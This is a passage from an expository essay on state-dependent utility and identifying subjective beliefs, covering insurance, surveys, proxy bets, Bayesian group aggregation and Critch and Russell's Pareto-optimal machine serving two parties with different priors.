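Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, had tried to use fewer hypothetical preferences. The theorist picks one auxiliary probability distribution over the states and asks how the agent would rank acts if it held those beliefs. The agent could face each of these comparisons if its beliefs changed. A consistency axiom, which the paper gives in two versions, ties these rankings to the agent's actual preferences.

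Suppose the observer asks the downhearted husband how he would bet if his wife's chance of survival were 0.8. Raising his payoff from $0 to $100 if she lives would then add 0.8 × 100 = 80 to his expected utility, and the same raise if she dies would add 0.2 × 50 = 10, a ratio of 8 to 1. In his actual bets the ratio is 2 to 1. If only his beliefs differ between the two cases, his actual odds on her survival must be a quarter of the stipulated 4 to 1, so they are even, which is correct.

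But the probability the observer infers depends on the stipulated figure and on the man reasoning from it faithfully. Suppose he can't accept 0.8 and answers as though it were 0.6. The ratio would then be 60 to 20, or 3 to 1, and the observer would conclude that his odds are two thirds of 4 to 1, or 8 to 3, which is a probability of 8/11, or about 0.73. With a stipulated figure of 0.5, which he finds easy to accept, the observer would have got 1/2. The axioms for a single auxiliary distribution don't rule out this disagreement, and Karni and Mongin object that the theorist's choice of distribution is arbitrary and that the resulting probability is not guaranteed to be unique.

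Karni and Schmeidler's stronger axioms would reveal the problem. When the stipulated probability is 0.5, his answers imply that money is worth twice as much to him if she lives. When it is 0.8, they imply that money is worth only three quarters as much to him if she lives. No single utility over pairs fits both, so his full ranking of lotteries would violate the independence axiom. The impossible comparisons are therefore necessary, because they hold the utility fixed while the stipulated beliefs change. Karni and Mongin add that the probability derived from the stronger axioms has a useful "stability" property.

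Both theorems use lotteries as outcomes. Wakker (1987), in *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility*, adapted the 1983 theorem to ordinary sums of money or bundles of goods. For money, requiring the agent's real and hypothetical rankings to match within each state is too weak, since everyone who likes money ranks sums in the same order, however quickly the value of extra money falls. Wakker instead compares how much different gains matter. If the agent's real choices show that going from $10 to $20 in some state matters at least as much as going from $50 to $70, its choices under the stipulated beliefs must not show the reverse.

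### Stopping at the product

Other theorists accept that choices leave probability and utility joined together and build the theory on the joint quantity. With finitely many states, the agent ranks acts by

V(f) = Σ_s V_s(f(s))

where V_s is a separate value function for each state. One may think of V_s(x) as p(s) · u(x, s), but the theory doesn't divide it. Rubin's weighted sums had the same character. Gérard Debreu had already proved in 1960 that a ranking of this kind exists if the agent's preferences are continuous, it prefers more to less in every state that matters to it, and it satisfies the sure-thing principle. The proof needs at least three states that matter, and with only two an extra condition is necessary.

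Savage's theory has infinitely many states, so the sum over states has to be replaced. The usual replacement is an integral, but that needs a probability, and there is none here. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, solved this by placing each act between two acts with finitely many outcomes, one slightly better in every state and the other slightly worse, and letting the gap shrink. Their method needs a continuity condition. Without it, an act that pays between $1 and $2 in every state could rank below receiving nothing. Brian Hill published another representation for Savage's framework in 2010.

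Wakker and Zank's conditions amount to Savage's postulates without P4. Their theory covers the cautious husband, whose attitude to risk changes if his wife dies, but not the ascetic, because it assumes that more money is better in every event that matters.

The values predict any choice between acts, and Nau has argued that they are enough for much of the behaviour that economists study. Bayes' rule can also update them on new evidence, because its multipliers apply to the values directly. If a test result is three times as likely when the patient will survive as when she will die, the downhearted husband's ratio of 2 to 1 becomes 6 to 1. Wakker and Zank prove that an agent's preferences change in this way exactly when the news leaves its preferences within each competing hypothesis unchanged. They conclude that the sure-thing principle matters more to Bayesian updating than prior probabilities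 do.

If the husband's ratio rises from 2 to 6, an observer can infer that he took the evidence to favour survival by 3 to 1, even without knowing what he believed before or afterwards. The inference fails if the news also changed how much he values money in either state.

Some familiar economic results still need a probability. In 1965 Arrow showed that a risk-averse investor will put at least a little money into a risky asset exactly when its expected return is higher than a safe asset's. Suppose an asset gains $3 if Mrs Smith lives and loses $4 if she dies. The downhearted husband expects to lose 50 cents on it, but he buys it because the $4 loss counts as only 2 to him, which makes the asset's value 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. Arrow's result therefore fails when the expected return is calculated from his beliefs.

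Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, restore the result by picking a convenient probability. They rescale the utility in every state so that, at the agent's present wealth, one more dollar is worth the same in each. For the downhearted husband, this gives a probability of 2/3 for survival and an expected gain of about 67 cents, so Arrow's rule again predicts that he buys. They acknowledge that this probability need not match the agent's beliefs. It can also change with wealth. For the cautious husband, whose utility is x if she lives and √x if she dies, the rescaled probability of her survival is 10/11 if he has $25 and 20/21 if he has $100, though he believes it is 1/2 in both cases.

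The undivided values also can't always be used to predict behaviour. Suppose a surgeon whom Mr Smith trusts completely tells him that his wife's chance of survival is 0.8, and he adopts that figure. His bets will then favour survival by 8 to 1. An observer who described him as giving her a probability of 2/3 and valuing money equally in both states would expect 4 to 1, and one who knew only that his ratio had been 2 to 1 could not make a prediction. The undivided values are enough when the observer knows how strongly the news favours one state over another. When the news is itself a probability, its effect on his bets depends on what he believed before. Baccelli mentions another exception, which Karni described in 2008. When people act in turn and respond to one another, a description that fits someone's separate choices can predict their behaviour wrongly.

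## 1990 onward: Separating beliefs from utilities with surveys, information and proxies

Drèze's method for separating probability from utility required an agent with some influence over events, and Karni and Schmeidler's required answers about hypothetical choices that nobody could offer. Since 1990 economists have also used evidence that is easier to collect, including survey answers about pay and happiness, the way choices vary with information, and bets on a related event. The surveys provide evidence of state dependence, because they show that illness and injury change what money is worth to people.

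### What an insurance purchase reveals

Suppose a woman will have $55,000 to spend this year if she stays well. If she falls ill, lost wages and medical bills will leave her with $20,000. An insurer charges π dollars for each dollar that it will pay if she falls ill. One more dollar of cover costs her π if she stays well and gains her 1 − π if she falls ill, so she stops buying when the expected loss and the expected gain are equal:

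p(well) · u′(c_w, well) · π = p(ill) · u′(c_i, ill) · (1 − π)

Here c_w and c_i are the sums she will have to spend in each state, and u′ is the marginal utility of money there. Dividing both sides by π(1 − π) gives

p(well) · u′(c_w, well) / (1 − π) = p(ill) · u′(c_i, ill) / π

A dollar paid only if she is ill costs π, and one paid only if she is well costs 1 − π, because the two together guarantee a dollar. The condition therefore means that probability times marginal utility, divided by price, is the same in both states, and it extends to any number of states. If the price is fair, so that π equals p(ill), the condition reduces to Arrow's rule that marginal utility should be equal in every state.

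Suppose her chance of illness is 0.2 and insurance costs 20 cents per dollar of cover. If the utility of $c is ln c in both states, marginal utility is 1/c, and she wants the same sum whether she is ill or well. She pays $7,000 for $35,000 of cover and has $48,000 either way. Now suppose that illness reduces the value of every extra dollar by a fifth, perhaps because she can no longer travel, so that her utility when ill is 0.8 · ln c. She then wants 0.8/c_i to equal 1/c_w, where c_i and c_w are the sums she has when ill and when well. She pays $5,000 for $25,000 of cover and has $50,000 if well and $40,000 if ill.

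An observer who assumed that health makes no difference to the value of money would think she was underrating the risk. With marginal utility 1/c in both states, the condition becomes p(ill)/(40,000 × 0.2) = p(well)/(50,000 × 0.8), which gives illness a probability of 1/6 instead of 1/5. At a price of 25 cents, a buyer who valued money equally in both states would also choose to have less when ill, three quarters as much as when well. The observer can see the price but needs other evidence of the value of money in illness.

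### Surveys of workers and of older people

One source is what people say they would want to be paid for taking a risk. W. Kip Viscusi and William Evans used it in *Utility Functions That Depend on Health Status* (1990). Their data came from a survey that asked chemical workers to imagine that a substance with a particular warning label had replaced the chemicals they handled. The workers rated how dangerous the job would then be and stated how much extra pay they would require. Let p be the risk a worker states, w the pay that would just make up for it and b the worker's income after an injury. Each pair of answers supplies an equation:

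(1 − p) · u(w, uninjured) + p · u(b, injured) = utility of the present job

Because the worker has stated the probability, only the utilities remain unknown, and the answers of workers with different wages and risks help to estimate them. Viscusi and Evans concluded that an injury lowers both a worker's utility and the value of an extra dollar to that worker.

The method assumes that the workers reported their beliefs accurately and would have accepted the pay they named, though anyone asked about a raise has a reason to name a high figure. It also assumes a formula for utility, because each worker gave too few answers to determine the whole curve.

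Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, raises a related difficulty with the economist Adeline Delavande's study of birth control. Delavande combined women's stated chances of pregnancy with the methods they chose to infer how much they valued each outcome. That inference works only if the women reported their beliefs accurately, and their obvious stake in whether they became pregnant could have distorted their answers.

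Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo (2013), in *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?*, avoided probabilities by asking how people felt after falling ill. They combined reports of well-being with data on health and long-run income, all from the Health and Retirement Study, which follows older Americans over many years.

As an invented example, suppose that among healthy people the richer group reports a well-being of 7.0 and the poorer group 6.0, while among people with several chronic diseases the scores are 6.3 and 5.5. Extra income is associated with 1.0 points of well-being in health but only 0.8 in illness, so the marginal utility of money is a fifth lower in illness. This can't be inferred just from the fact that sick people report lower well-being at both income levels.

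Their estimates imply that marginal utility falls by 10% to 25%, relative to its level in a person with no chronic diseases, when the number of chronic diseases rises by one standard deviation. The result held across many specifications, and they clearly rejected the hypothesis of no state dependence. The 2008 working paper by Finkelstein and colleagues gave a more cautious estimate of the size, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 17%. The 10% to 25% range is a spread of point estimates, not a confidence interval, so the evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size.

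An observer can use such a figure to correct the insurance calculation. The observer inferred odds of illness of 1 to 5 from the woman's purchase by assuming she valued money equally in sickness and in health. Dividing these odds by 0.9 or by 0.75 gives a probability of about 0.18 or 0.21, a range that contains her real belief of 0.20. The correction's accuracy depends on how closely she resembles the average older American, and an average can't show how much a particular husband would value money as a widower.

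The method also assumes that a step on the well-being scale means the same to a sick person as to a healthy one. If sick people avoided the top of the scale however well off they were, the scores of rich and poor sick people would move closer together, and the observer would mistake a habit of answering for a fall in marginal utility. To recover beliefs, the observer must also assume that the well-being people report in illness is the quantity that guided their choices before they fell ill. Someone who has never been seriously ill may expect well-being in illness to be quite different from what sick people report.

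### Choices that vary with information

The way beliefs change with new information can help to reveal them. Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, used this to recover both beliefs and state-dependent utilities from stochastic choice, meaning choices that vary in ways an observer can't predict. For example, a loan officer's decisions look random to someone who can't see the confidential reports behind them.

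In an example with invented numbers, the officer thinks 80% of applicants will repay. Reports are favourable for 90% of applicants who would repay and for 40% of those who would default, so the share of all reports that are favourable is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. By Bayes' rule, the officer's probability of repayment is 0.72/0.8 = 0.9 after a favourable report and 0.08/0.2 = 0.4 after an unfavourable one. The officer might be fired if the applicant defaults, so a dollar is worth twice as much to the officer in that case.

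The observer knows none of these figures. For each applicant, the observer lets the officer choose between $10 if the applicant repays and another sum if the applicant defaults, and varies that sum across applicants. Before reading a report, the officer is indifferent when the sum is $20, because 0.8 × 10 and 0.2 × 2 × 20 both equal 8. After reading it, the officer always bets on repayment if the sum is below $3.33 and never does if it is above $45. In between, the officer bets on repayment for 80% of applicants, from which the observer can infer that 80% of reports are favourable.

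| | Before the report | After a favourable report | After an unfavourable report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum on default that is as good as $10 on repayment | $20 | $45 | $3.33 |
| Probability of repayment if a dollar is worth the same either way | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Probability of repayment if a dollar is worth twice as much after a default | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

A Bayesian's probabilities after reading a report must average out to the probability before reading it. The middle row fails this test because 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.25 is about 0.70, while the starting probability is 0.67. The last row passes because 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8, which matches its starting probability. No other ratio of values would pass. Rescaling the utilities would still explain every bet, but it would not preserve the averages.

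The simplest version of the idea uses two levels of information, none and a report. UC Irvine's *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016), the summary of a talk by Lu, describes a result of this kind, in which preferences before a signal and random choices after it identify the agent's prior probabilities, the reliability of the signals and the state-dependent utilities.

The 2019 theorem allows both levels to be informative, provided one is strictly more informative than the other. Lu's sense of "more informative" is weaker than the standard definition by the statistician David Blackwell, under which one source is more informative than another if adding noise to the first would reproduce the second.

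If the observer already knows how reliable the reports are, one level is enough. The observer knows the figures of 90% and 40%, sees that 80% of reports are favourable, and solves 0.9q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.8 to find that q, the officer's prior, is 0.8. The observer can then infer from the switch at $45 that a dollar is worth twice as much after a default. So the observer must know either the reliability of the information in each state or that one treatment is more informative than the other.

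Lu suggests using the method to detect bias in hiring, lending and medical advice, where one person makes many similar decisions. The method can't be used on a single event because, as Tsakas objects, nobody can observe how often a wife would make each choice about her husband's one illness, or how often a partisan would make each choice about one presidential election.

The loan example also assumes that the officer expects favourable reports as often as they really come. Suppose that only 60% of applicants repay, but the officer still believes that 80% will. Then 70% of the reports are favourable, while the officer's three switching points stay the same. The averages now balance at a prior of 0.6, with a dollar worth three quarters as much after a default as after a repayment. The calculation therefore gives the true repayment rate instead of the officer's belief, and wrongly attributes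 the officer's optimism to utility.

An observer could easily collect frequencies from a neural network by running it on thousands of similar cases. It is harder to justify the assumption that information changes beliefs but not utilities. If a network reads that some files belong to a live system, this may change the weights on its values as well as its estimate of the danger, and the averages would then mix the two changes.

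### A wife, a drug trial and a proxy

Tsakas's own method works for single events. It starts from a variant of the example in Aumann's letter. Guillain-Barré syndrome has paralysed a man, and his wife is unsure whether he will recover within a year. Extra money is worth more to her if he recovers. She is indifferent about buying a policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, so she would gain $90,000 if he stays paralysed and lose $10,000 if he recovers. If a dollar were worth the same to her either way, her indifference would mean she thought his chance of recovery was 90%.

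Paying her for an accurate forecast would produce the same error. The most popular scheme, the quadratic scoring rule, pays a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. A risk-neutral person does best by reporting her own odds multiplied by the relative value of a dollar in the two states. If she really gives him a 10% chance and a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers, she will report odds of 1/9 × 81, or 9 to 1, which is again 90%. Almost all the standard schemes have this weakness, because choosing a report amounts to choosing a bet. Karni and Jean-Yves Jaffray proposed three exceptions in 1999, but two of them only approach the right answer as the stakes grow without limit.

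Tsakas has the wife bet instead on a proxy, a second uncertain matter that is correlated with the event of interest and in which the agent has no stake once that event is settled. Suppose the husband is in a trial where half the patients receive a new drug and half a placebo. His wife knows the split but not which he received.

The observer asks her how likely it is that the patient took the drug if he recovers, and how likely it is if he stays paralysed. The observer then pays her for accuracy only on the answer that matches what happened. Given that he has recovered, a dollar is worth the same to her whichever treatment he had, so its value cancels as it did in the bets on the weather. Her answers are therefore honest. Suppose they are 0.80 if he recovers and 0.40 if he does not.

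Her overall probability that he took the drug must be 0.50. If λ is her probability that he recovers, then

0.80λ + 0.40(1 − λ) = 0.50

and λ = 0.25. Multiplying gives her probability for each combination.

| | He recovers | He stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The 25% includes the hope that the drug has given her. The observer finds what she believed without that hope by looking only at the placebo row, because a placebo should not change his chances. Her original belief was 0.05/0.50 = 10%.

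Once the observer knows the person's belief, they can infer the value of money from the insurance policy, which gives the figure of 81. Tsakas chose the numbers for illustration. If a real person's choices gave 81, the observer would have more reason to doubt the proxy than to believe that the value of a dollar to anyone could differ that much.

### How a proxy can fail

The theorem needs four conditions, and every one of them could fail in the drug trial.

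| Condition | In the drug trial | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Once the event is settled, the agent has no stake in the proxy. | Given his health, she does not care which treatment he had. | The drug has lasting side effects. |
| Some result of the proxy leaves the agent's original belief unchanged. | The placebo does nothing. | Taking part in a trial helps patients recover, even on a placebo. |
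| The agent accepts a known probability for the proxy. | She believes the figure of 50%. | She suspects that doctors give the drug to the most promising patients. |
| The proxy is informative enough about the event. | She thinks the drug makes a difference. | She thinks it is useless, and answers 0.50 both times. |

For an event with more than two possible results, the last condition requires the proxy to have at least as many results as the event, with linearly independent probabilities, much as Drèze required of actions. This is the only condition that choices can confirm once the observer assumes that the agent has no stake in the proxy. Choices can sometimes refute the other conditions but never establish them, so the observer has to defend them by common sense.

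Small failures of the assumptions can cause large errors. Suppose she thinks his chance of having received the drug was 60%, but her beliefs about the effects of the drug and the placebo are unchanged. She will answer 0.86 and 0.50, and an observer who still uses 50% will conclude that she is certain he will stay paralysed. Now suppose instead that a side effect makes money worth twice as much to her if he recovers on the drug. Her first answer rises to 0.89, and the observer puts her original belief at about 4.5% instead of 10%. If the side effect doubled the value of money whether or not he recovered, her answers would be 0.89 and 0.57. Both are above 0.50, so no average of them can equal it, and the observer would at least know that something was wrong.

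Honest mistakes also change the result. Answering 0.75 where she meant 0.80 raises it from 10% to 14%, and answering 0.45 where she meant 0.40 lowers it to 6%. Errors matter more when the two answers are closer together, so a drug with a weak effect would make a poor proxy. The question is also awkward because she has to reason backwards from her husband's recovery to its cause. Tsakas acknowledges that people have trouble with such reasoning and with updating their beliefs. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* proposes using additional data on how each person updates to correct for the latter.

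The best argument for the method is that the observer can choose the proxy after seeing what might go wrong. If the placebo effect is a worry, the observer might use a harmless gene that half of all men carry and that is known to correlate with recovery. Her original belief is the one she holds before learning whether he has the gene, so the same two answers would put it at 25%. Tsakas compares this freedom with the use of instrumental variables in econometrics, where a researcher who can't defend an assumption about one variable looks for another for which a similar assumption is reasonable. Unlike Drèze's methods, a proxy also works for events that have already happened.

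Where no proxy exists, the observer can build one from experts' predictions. The observer puts a green ball in an urn for each expert who predicts recovery and a red ball for each who predicts paralysis, then adds equal numbers of green and red balls that stand for no prediction. Suppose a ball drawn at random is green. The observer tells the wife this and what share of the green balls represent real predictions. The observer then asks her how likely it is that this ball represents a real prediction if her husband recovers, and how likely if he does not. When half of the green balls represent real predictions, she will again answer 0.80 and 0.40 if she thinks that experts predict recovery for 90% of the patients who recover and 15% of those who don't, but the observer does not need to know these two percentages.

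The weak point is that the share can reveal information about her husband even if the ball is blank. If she knows that the urn holds ten predictions and ten blanks, she can infer from a share of one half that five of the ten experts expect him to recover. The observer would therefore at least have to conceal the number of blanks.

*Belief Identification by Proxy* (Tsakas 2026), published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, proves the theorem and suggests uses for it, such as finding out how far partisans' confident election forecasts reflect their beliefs and how far they reflect what money would be worth to them after a defeat. It reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how well people answer the questions. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* (Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli 2020) deals with a different stake, people's preference, reported by psychologists, for betting on their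 own ability over an equivalent random draw. It proposes a separate method to reduce the effect of that preference.

An observer who only wants to know whether a forecast is too high or too low can manage with one extra question. In *Identification of misreported beliefs*, a voter first states a candidate's chance of winning, under a scheme that pays in chances of a fixed prize. The experimenter then offers a choice of two coin tosses. In one, heads brings the voter the prize and the candidate's campaign a donation, and tails brings neither. In the other, heads brings only the prize and tails only the donation. If the voter thinks the donation raises the candidate's chance by m, the first toss is worth more by

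½ · m · [d(win) − d(lose)]

where d is the utility of the prize in each case. A voter who picks the first toss values the prize more if the candidate wins, and for that reason has stated too high a chance. The experimenter doesn't need to know m, only that it is positive.

Each of these methods adds some data to ordinary bets and depends on an assumption that the bets can't test.

| Method | Extra data | Assumption it rests on |
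|---|---|---|
| Stated risk premiums (Viscusi and Evans) | The risk each worker perceives and the pay that would make up for it | Workers state both accurately, and the chosen formula for utility is right. |
| Reported well-being (Finkelstein and colleagues) | Health, long-run income and well-being for many people | The well-being scale means the same in sickness and in health. |
| Random choice under different information (Lu) | Choice frequencies under two levels of information, or under one of known reliability | The agent is Bayesian, and information changes its beliefs but not its utilities. |
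| Bets on a proxy (Tsakas) | Beliefs about the proxy given each state, and a known probability for the proxy | The agent has no stake in the proxy once the state is settled, and some result of the proxy leaves its original belief unchanged. |
| One extra coin toss (*Identification of misreported beliefs*) | One choice that pairs a prize with an action by the experimenter | The action shifts the probability in a known direction and does not change what the prize is worth. |

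## 1979 to 2018: When shifting weights record disagreement about facts

The formula for a network with context-dependent weights used a single set of probabilities for all of the network's values, but the parts of an agent may assign different probabilities. The members of a committee, or the joint owners of an AI system, may disagree about the facts as well as about what to aim for. The parts of one network could too, if they are separate enough to have their own forecasts. In such an agent, the weight on each part's values can change from one context to another even though the values themselves stay the same.

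### Averaging beliefs and utilities

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed that when a group and its members all maximize expected utility with the same probabilities, the Pareto principle determines the form of the group's utility. If the group follows every preference that all its members share, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. When the members' probabilities differ, the obvious extension is to average the probabilities too.

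Suppose that A puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.9 and B puts it at 0.3. A bookmaker offers to arrange a $10 bet between them, with A betting on rain, and charges each $1. The winner gains $9 and the loser loses $11. If utility is proportional to money, A expects to gain 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 11 = $7 and B expects to gain 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 11 = $3, so both want the bet. But a group that weights them equally loses an average of $1 whether or not it rains, so it refuses the bet whatever probability of rain it adopts. Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, point to this conflict between following unanimous preferences and avoiding acts that turn out worse in every state.

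Unequal weights can fix the problem with this bet, but only by creating problems with others. Hylland and Zeckhauser considered groups whose beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs and whose values only on the members' values in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (1979). They proved that if such a group adopts any belief its members share and never chooses an option that all of them like less than another, then one member dictates its beliefs. Philippe Mongin obtained a similar result in Savage's framework in 1995. His *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, a version of a 1998 article, contains a shorter proof for Anscombe and Aumann's framework.

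The proof starts from a group that respects unanimity, which must value acts by a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, with weights a_A and a_B. Pick a baseline outcome and set its utility to zero for everyone. An act that yields x in every state gives

u_0(x) = a_A · u_A(x) + a_B · u_B(x)

where u_0 is the group's utility. An act that yields x in state s and the baseline elsewhere gives

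p_0(s) · u_0(x) = a_A · p_A(s) · u_A(x) + a_B · p_B(s) · u_B(x)

Substituting the first equation into the second and rearranging gives

a_A · [p_0(s) − p_A(s)] · u_A(x) + a_B · [p_0(s) − p_B(s)] · u_B(x) = 0

This must hold for every x. If A's and B's tastes really differ, some changes in x affect only u_A and others only u_B, so each term must be zero. Any member with a non-zero weight must therefore have the same probabilities as the group. Since A and B disagree about rain, only one of them can have any weight. If we also require the group to prefer an act whenever one member prefers it and the other is indifferent, both weights must be positive, so no group preference can meet all the conditions.

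Weakening the assumptions about preferences has not helped much. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves another impossibility result for preferences more general than expected utility. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds the requirement that a group prefer an act only if at least one member does. A group that meets this requirement can respect all its members' preferences only if the members share a single probability distribution.

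### What state-dependent utility repairs, and what it costs

Mongin's proof uses the same u_0(x) in both equations, which assumes that the group's utility does not depend on the state. Without that assumption, only the second equation remains:

p_0(s) · u_0(x, s) = a_A · p_A(s) · u_A(x) + a_B · p_B(s) · u_B(x)

We can always solve the equation by choosing any positive probabilities for the group and dividing the right-hand side by p_0(s) to get the group's utility. Everyone keeps a positive weight, and the group never overrides a unanimous preference.

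But since any p_0 will do, the group's probability no longer means anything. In Mongin's example, an insurer asks experts to rank policies because it doesn't know how to find out the experts' probabilities. A weighted sum of the experts' preferences gives the insurer a consistent ranking of policies, but no estimate of the risk. Mongin did not regard this as a solution, because "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox".

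Mongin then gave the group's probability a meaning by using the method of Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, in which people also say how they would rank acts if they held a stipulated belief. This brings back part of the impossibility. With two members, in each state either the group adopts one member's probability, or the group and both members have the same utility there, apart from its scale and zero point. In one of his examples, two holidaymakers have different tastes in good weather but are indifferent among all activities in bad weather, so their disagreement about the probability of bad weather causes no trouble.

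Compromise can be easier with three members than with two. Mongin constructed a case with three states in which each member rules out a different state and gives the other two a probability of 1/2 each. The group gives each state 1/3 and still respects every unanimous preference. This works because, within each state, one member's utility is a combination of the others'. For two members, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1991) had already found that a compromise exists only under very restrictive conditions, even if utilities may depend on the state.

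One can instead question the Pareto principle. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) recounts that in 1997 Mongin gave the name "spurious unanimity" to agreement that arises because differences in belief and taste happen to offset each other. A and B agree to bet only because they disagree about the weather, and at least one of them is wrong. Mongin argued that a group should defer to its members about what they want, but should check their factual claims against evidence. He therefore leaned towards averaging beliefs and utilities separately and following unanimity only about outcomes. He admitted that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because judgements about outcomes also depend on beliefs about facts. For example, people think a hole in the ozone layer is bad because of what they believe it does.

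A group that takes this route must still decide how to average beliefs. If some news is twice as likely before a rainy day as before a dry one, it raises A's probability of rain from 0.9 to 0.95 and B's from 0.3 to 0.46, which average 0.70. But a group that started at the average of 0.6 and used Bayes' rule would reach 0.75. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that a group can be rational in both its choices and its updating only if it combines beliefs geometrically. With equal weights, this means taking the square root of the product of A's and B's odds, which gives a 0.66 chance of rain before the news.

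### Weights that reward good predictions

In 2017 Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked what two parties with different beliefs should want from a machine that will act for both of them. He gave a first version of the answer in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* and a second, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017). Before the machine observes anything, the parties choose a policy, a rule for what it will do after every possible series of observations. Each party evaluates policies by its own utility and its own prior, the probabilities it assigns before any observations. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for the other.

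Critch and Russell proved that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when there are starting weights w_A and w_B such that, after observations o, the machine takes the action a that maximizes

w_A · P_A(o) · E_A[u_A | o, a] + w_B · P_B(o) · E_B[u_B | o, a]

P_A(o) is the probability that A's prior gave to those observations, given the actions the machine had taken. The machine uses each party's own beliefs to estimate what is good for that party. The weight on each party then grows or shrinks according to how well that party predicted the observations.

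In the proof, the parties can toss a coin between any two policies, so the pairs of expected utilities they can reach form a convex set. Every point on the set's outer edge maximizes some weighted sum of the two utilities. This sum is also the expected utility of an imaginary agent who assigns probability w_A to a world that works as A believes and where A's utility counts, and probability w_B to the corresponding world for B. When this agent observes o, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of A's world by P_A(o) and the probability of B's by P_B(o). The weights therefore change as probabilities do, but their starting values can reflect bargaining power instead of anyone's opinion about the world.

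Critch and Russell illustrate the theorem with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each gets 30 units of utility from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 if the robot always halves it. No fixed weights on their utilities can give both of them 27. If Alice's share of the weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always halves the cake. Below 1/3 it gives Bob the whole cake whatever its colour, and above 2/3 it gives Alice the whole cake. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 the robot is indifferent between two divisions, but either Alice or Bob still expects at most 20 however it breaks the tie.

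If the parties have the same prior, P_A(o) always equals P_B(o), so the weights never change and Harsanyi's result follows as a special case. The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's priors and still disagree, because otherwise they might learn from each other. They must also stand by the policy after it has settled their bets, though Alice may regret the policy when she sees a green cake. Hayashi (2011), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, similarly argues that a group whose judgements are consistent over time can't ignore the past, although we usually expect a rational individual to ignore it.

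Mongin's objection applies here too, since the cake policy appeals to both only because one of them is badly wrong about its colour. Critch and Russell's practical defence is that two nations might agree to share a powerful AI system if each expected to gain, given its own beliefs, and might otherwise race to build their own. This seems a good reason for negotiators to accept such a policy, though it doesn't show that the resulting division is fair. Desai, Critch and Russell later built a simple agent of this kind and examined its behaviour in a simple environment (*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, 2018).

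### Rain and the reference probability

Now let A and B be two parts of one agent, with equal starting weights and the same beliefs about rain as before. Tomorrow the agent will look at the weather and then work on A's project, on B's project, or on each for half the day. A full day on a project is worth 1 to the part that wants it and 0 to the other, and a divided day is worth 0.6 to each. The weather doesn't affect the value of either project.

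| Weather | A: weight × probability | B: weight × probability | Sum | New weights on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Dry | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.125 and 0.875 |

If it rains, the agent works on A's project, which scores 0.75, compared with 0.6 for a divided day. If it is dry, the agent works on B's project, which scores 0.875. Based on their own probabilities, A expects 0.9 from this policy and B expects 0.7, both more than the 0.6 from always dividing the day.

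To an observer, the agent's values appear to change with the weather. In the rain, it gives A's project three times as much weight as B's, and on a dry day it gives A's only a seventh as much. We can also describe the agent in exactly those terms. Let v_A and v_B be the two parts' utilities. Before the weather is known, a plan that yields x if it rains and y if it is dry is worth

0.45 · v_A(x) + 0.15 · v_B(x) + 0.05 · v_A(y) + 0.35 · v_B(y)

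which equals

0.6 · [0.75 · v_A(x) + 0.25 · v_B(x)] + 0.4 · [0.125 · v_A(y) + 0.875 · v_B(y)]

This is the subjective expected utility of a single agent that gives rain a probability of 0.6 and has the state-dependent utility shown in the brackets. The 0.6 is only a reference probability, because a different probability paired with a rescaled utility predicts the same choices, as Rubin and Arrow noticed.

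| Reference probability of rain | Utility if it rains | Utility if it is dry | Value of A's project in rain and B's when dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.75 v_A + 0.25 v_B | 0.125 v_A + 0.875 v_B | 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.875 = 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 v_A + 0.3 v_B | 0.1 v_A + 0.7 v_B | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 2.25 v_A + 0.75 v_B | 0.0625 v_A + 0.4375 v_B | 0.2 × 2.25 + 0.8 × 0.4375 = 0.8 |

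The average of 0.9 and 0.3 that gives 0.6 is not necessarily what the agent really believes, because it depends on the starting weights, which depend on the arbitrary scales of v_A and v_B. If we measure A's values in units half as large, every v_A doubles, and the same agent's starting weights become 1/3 and 2/3. The average is then 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.5.

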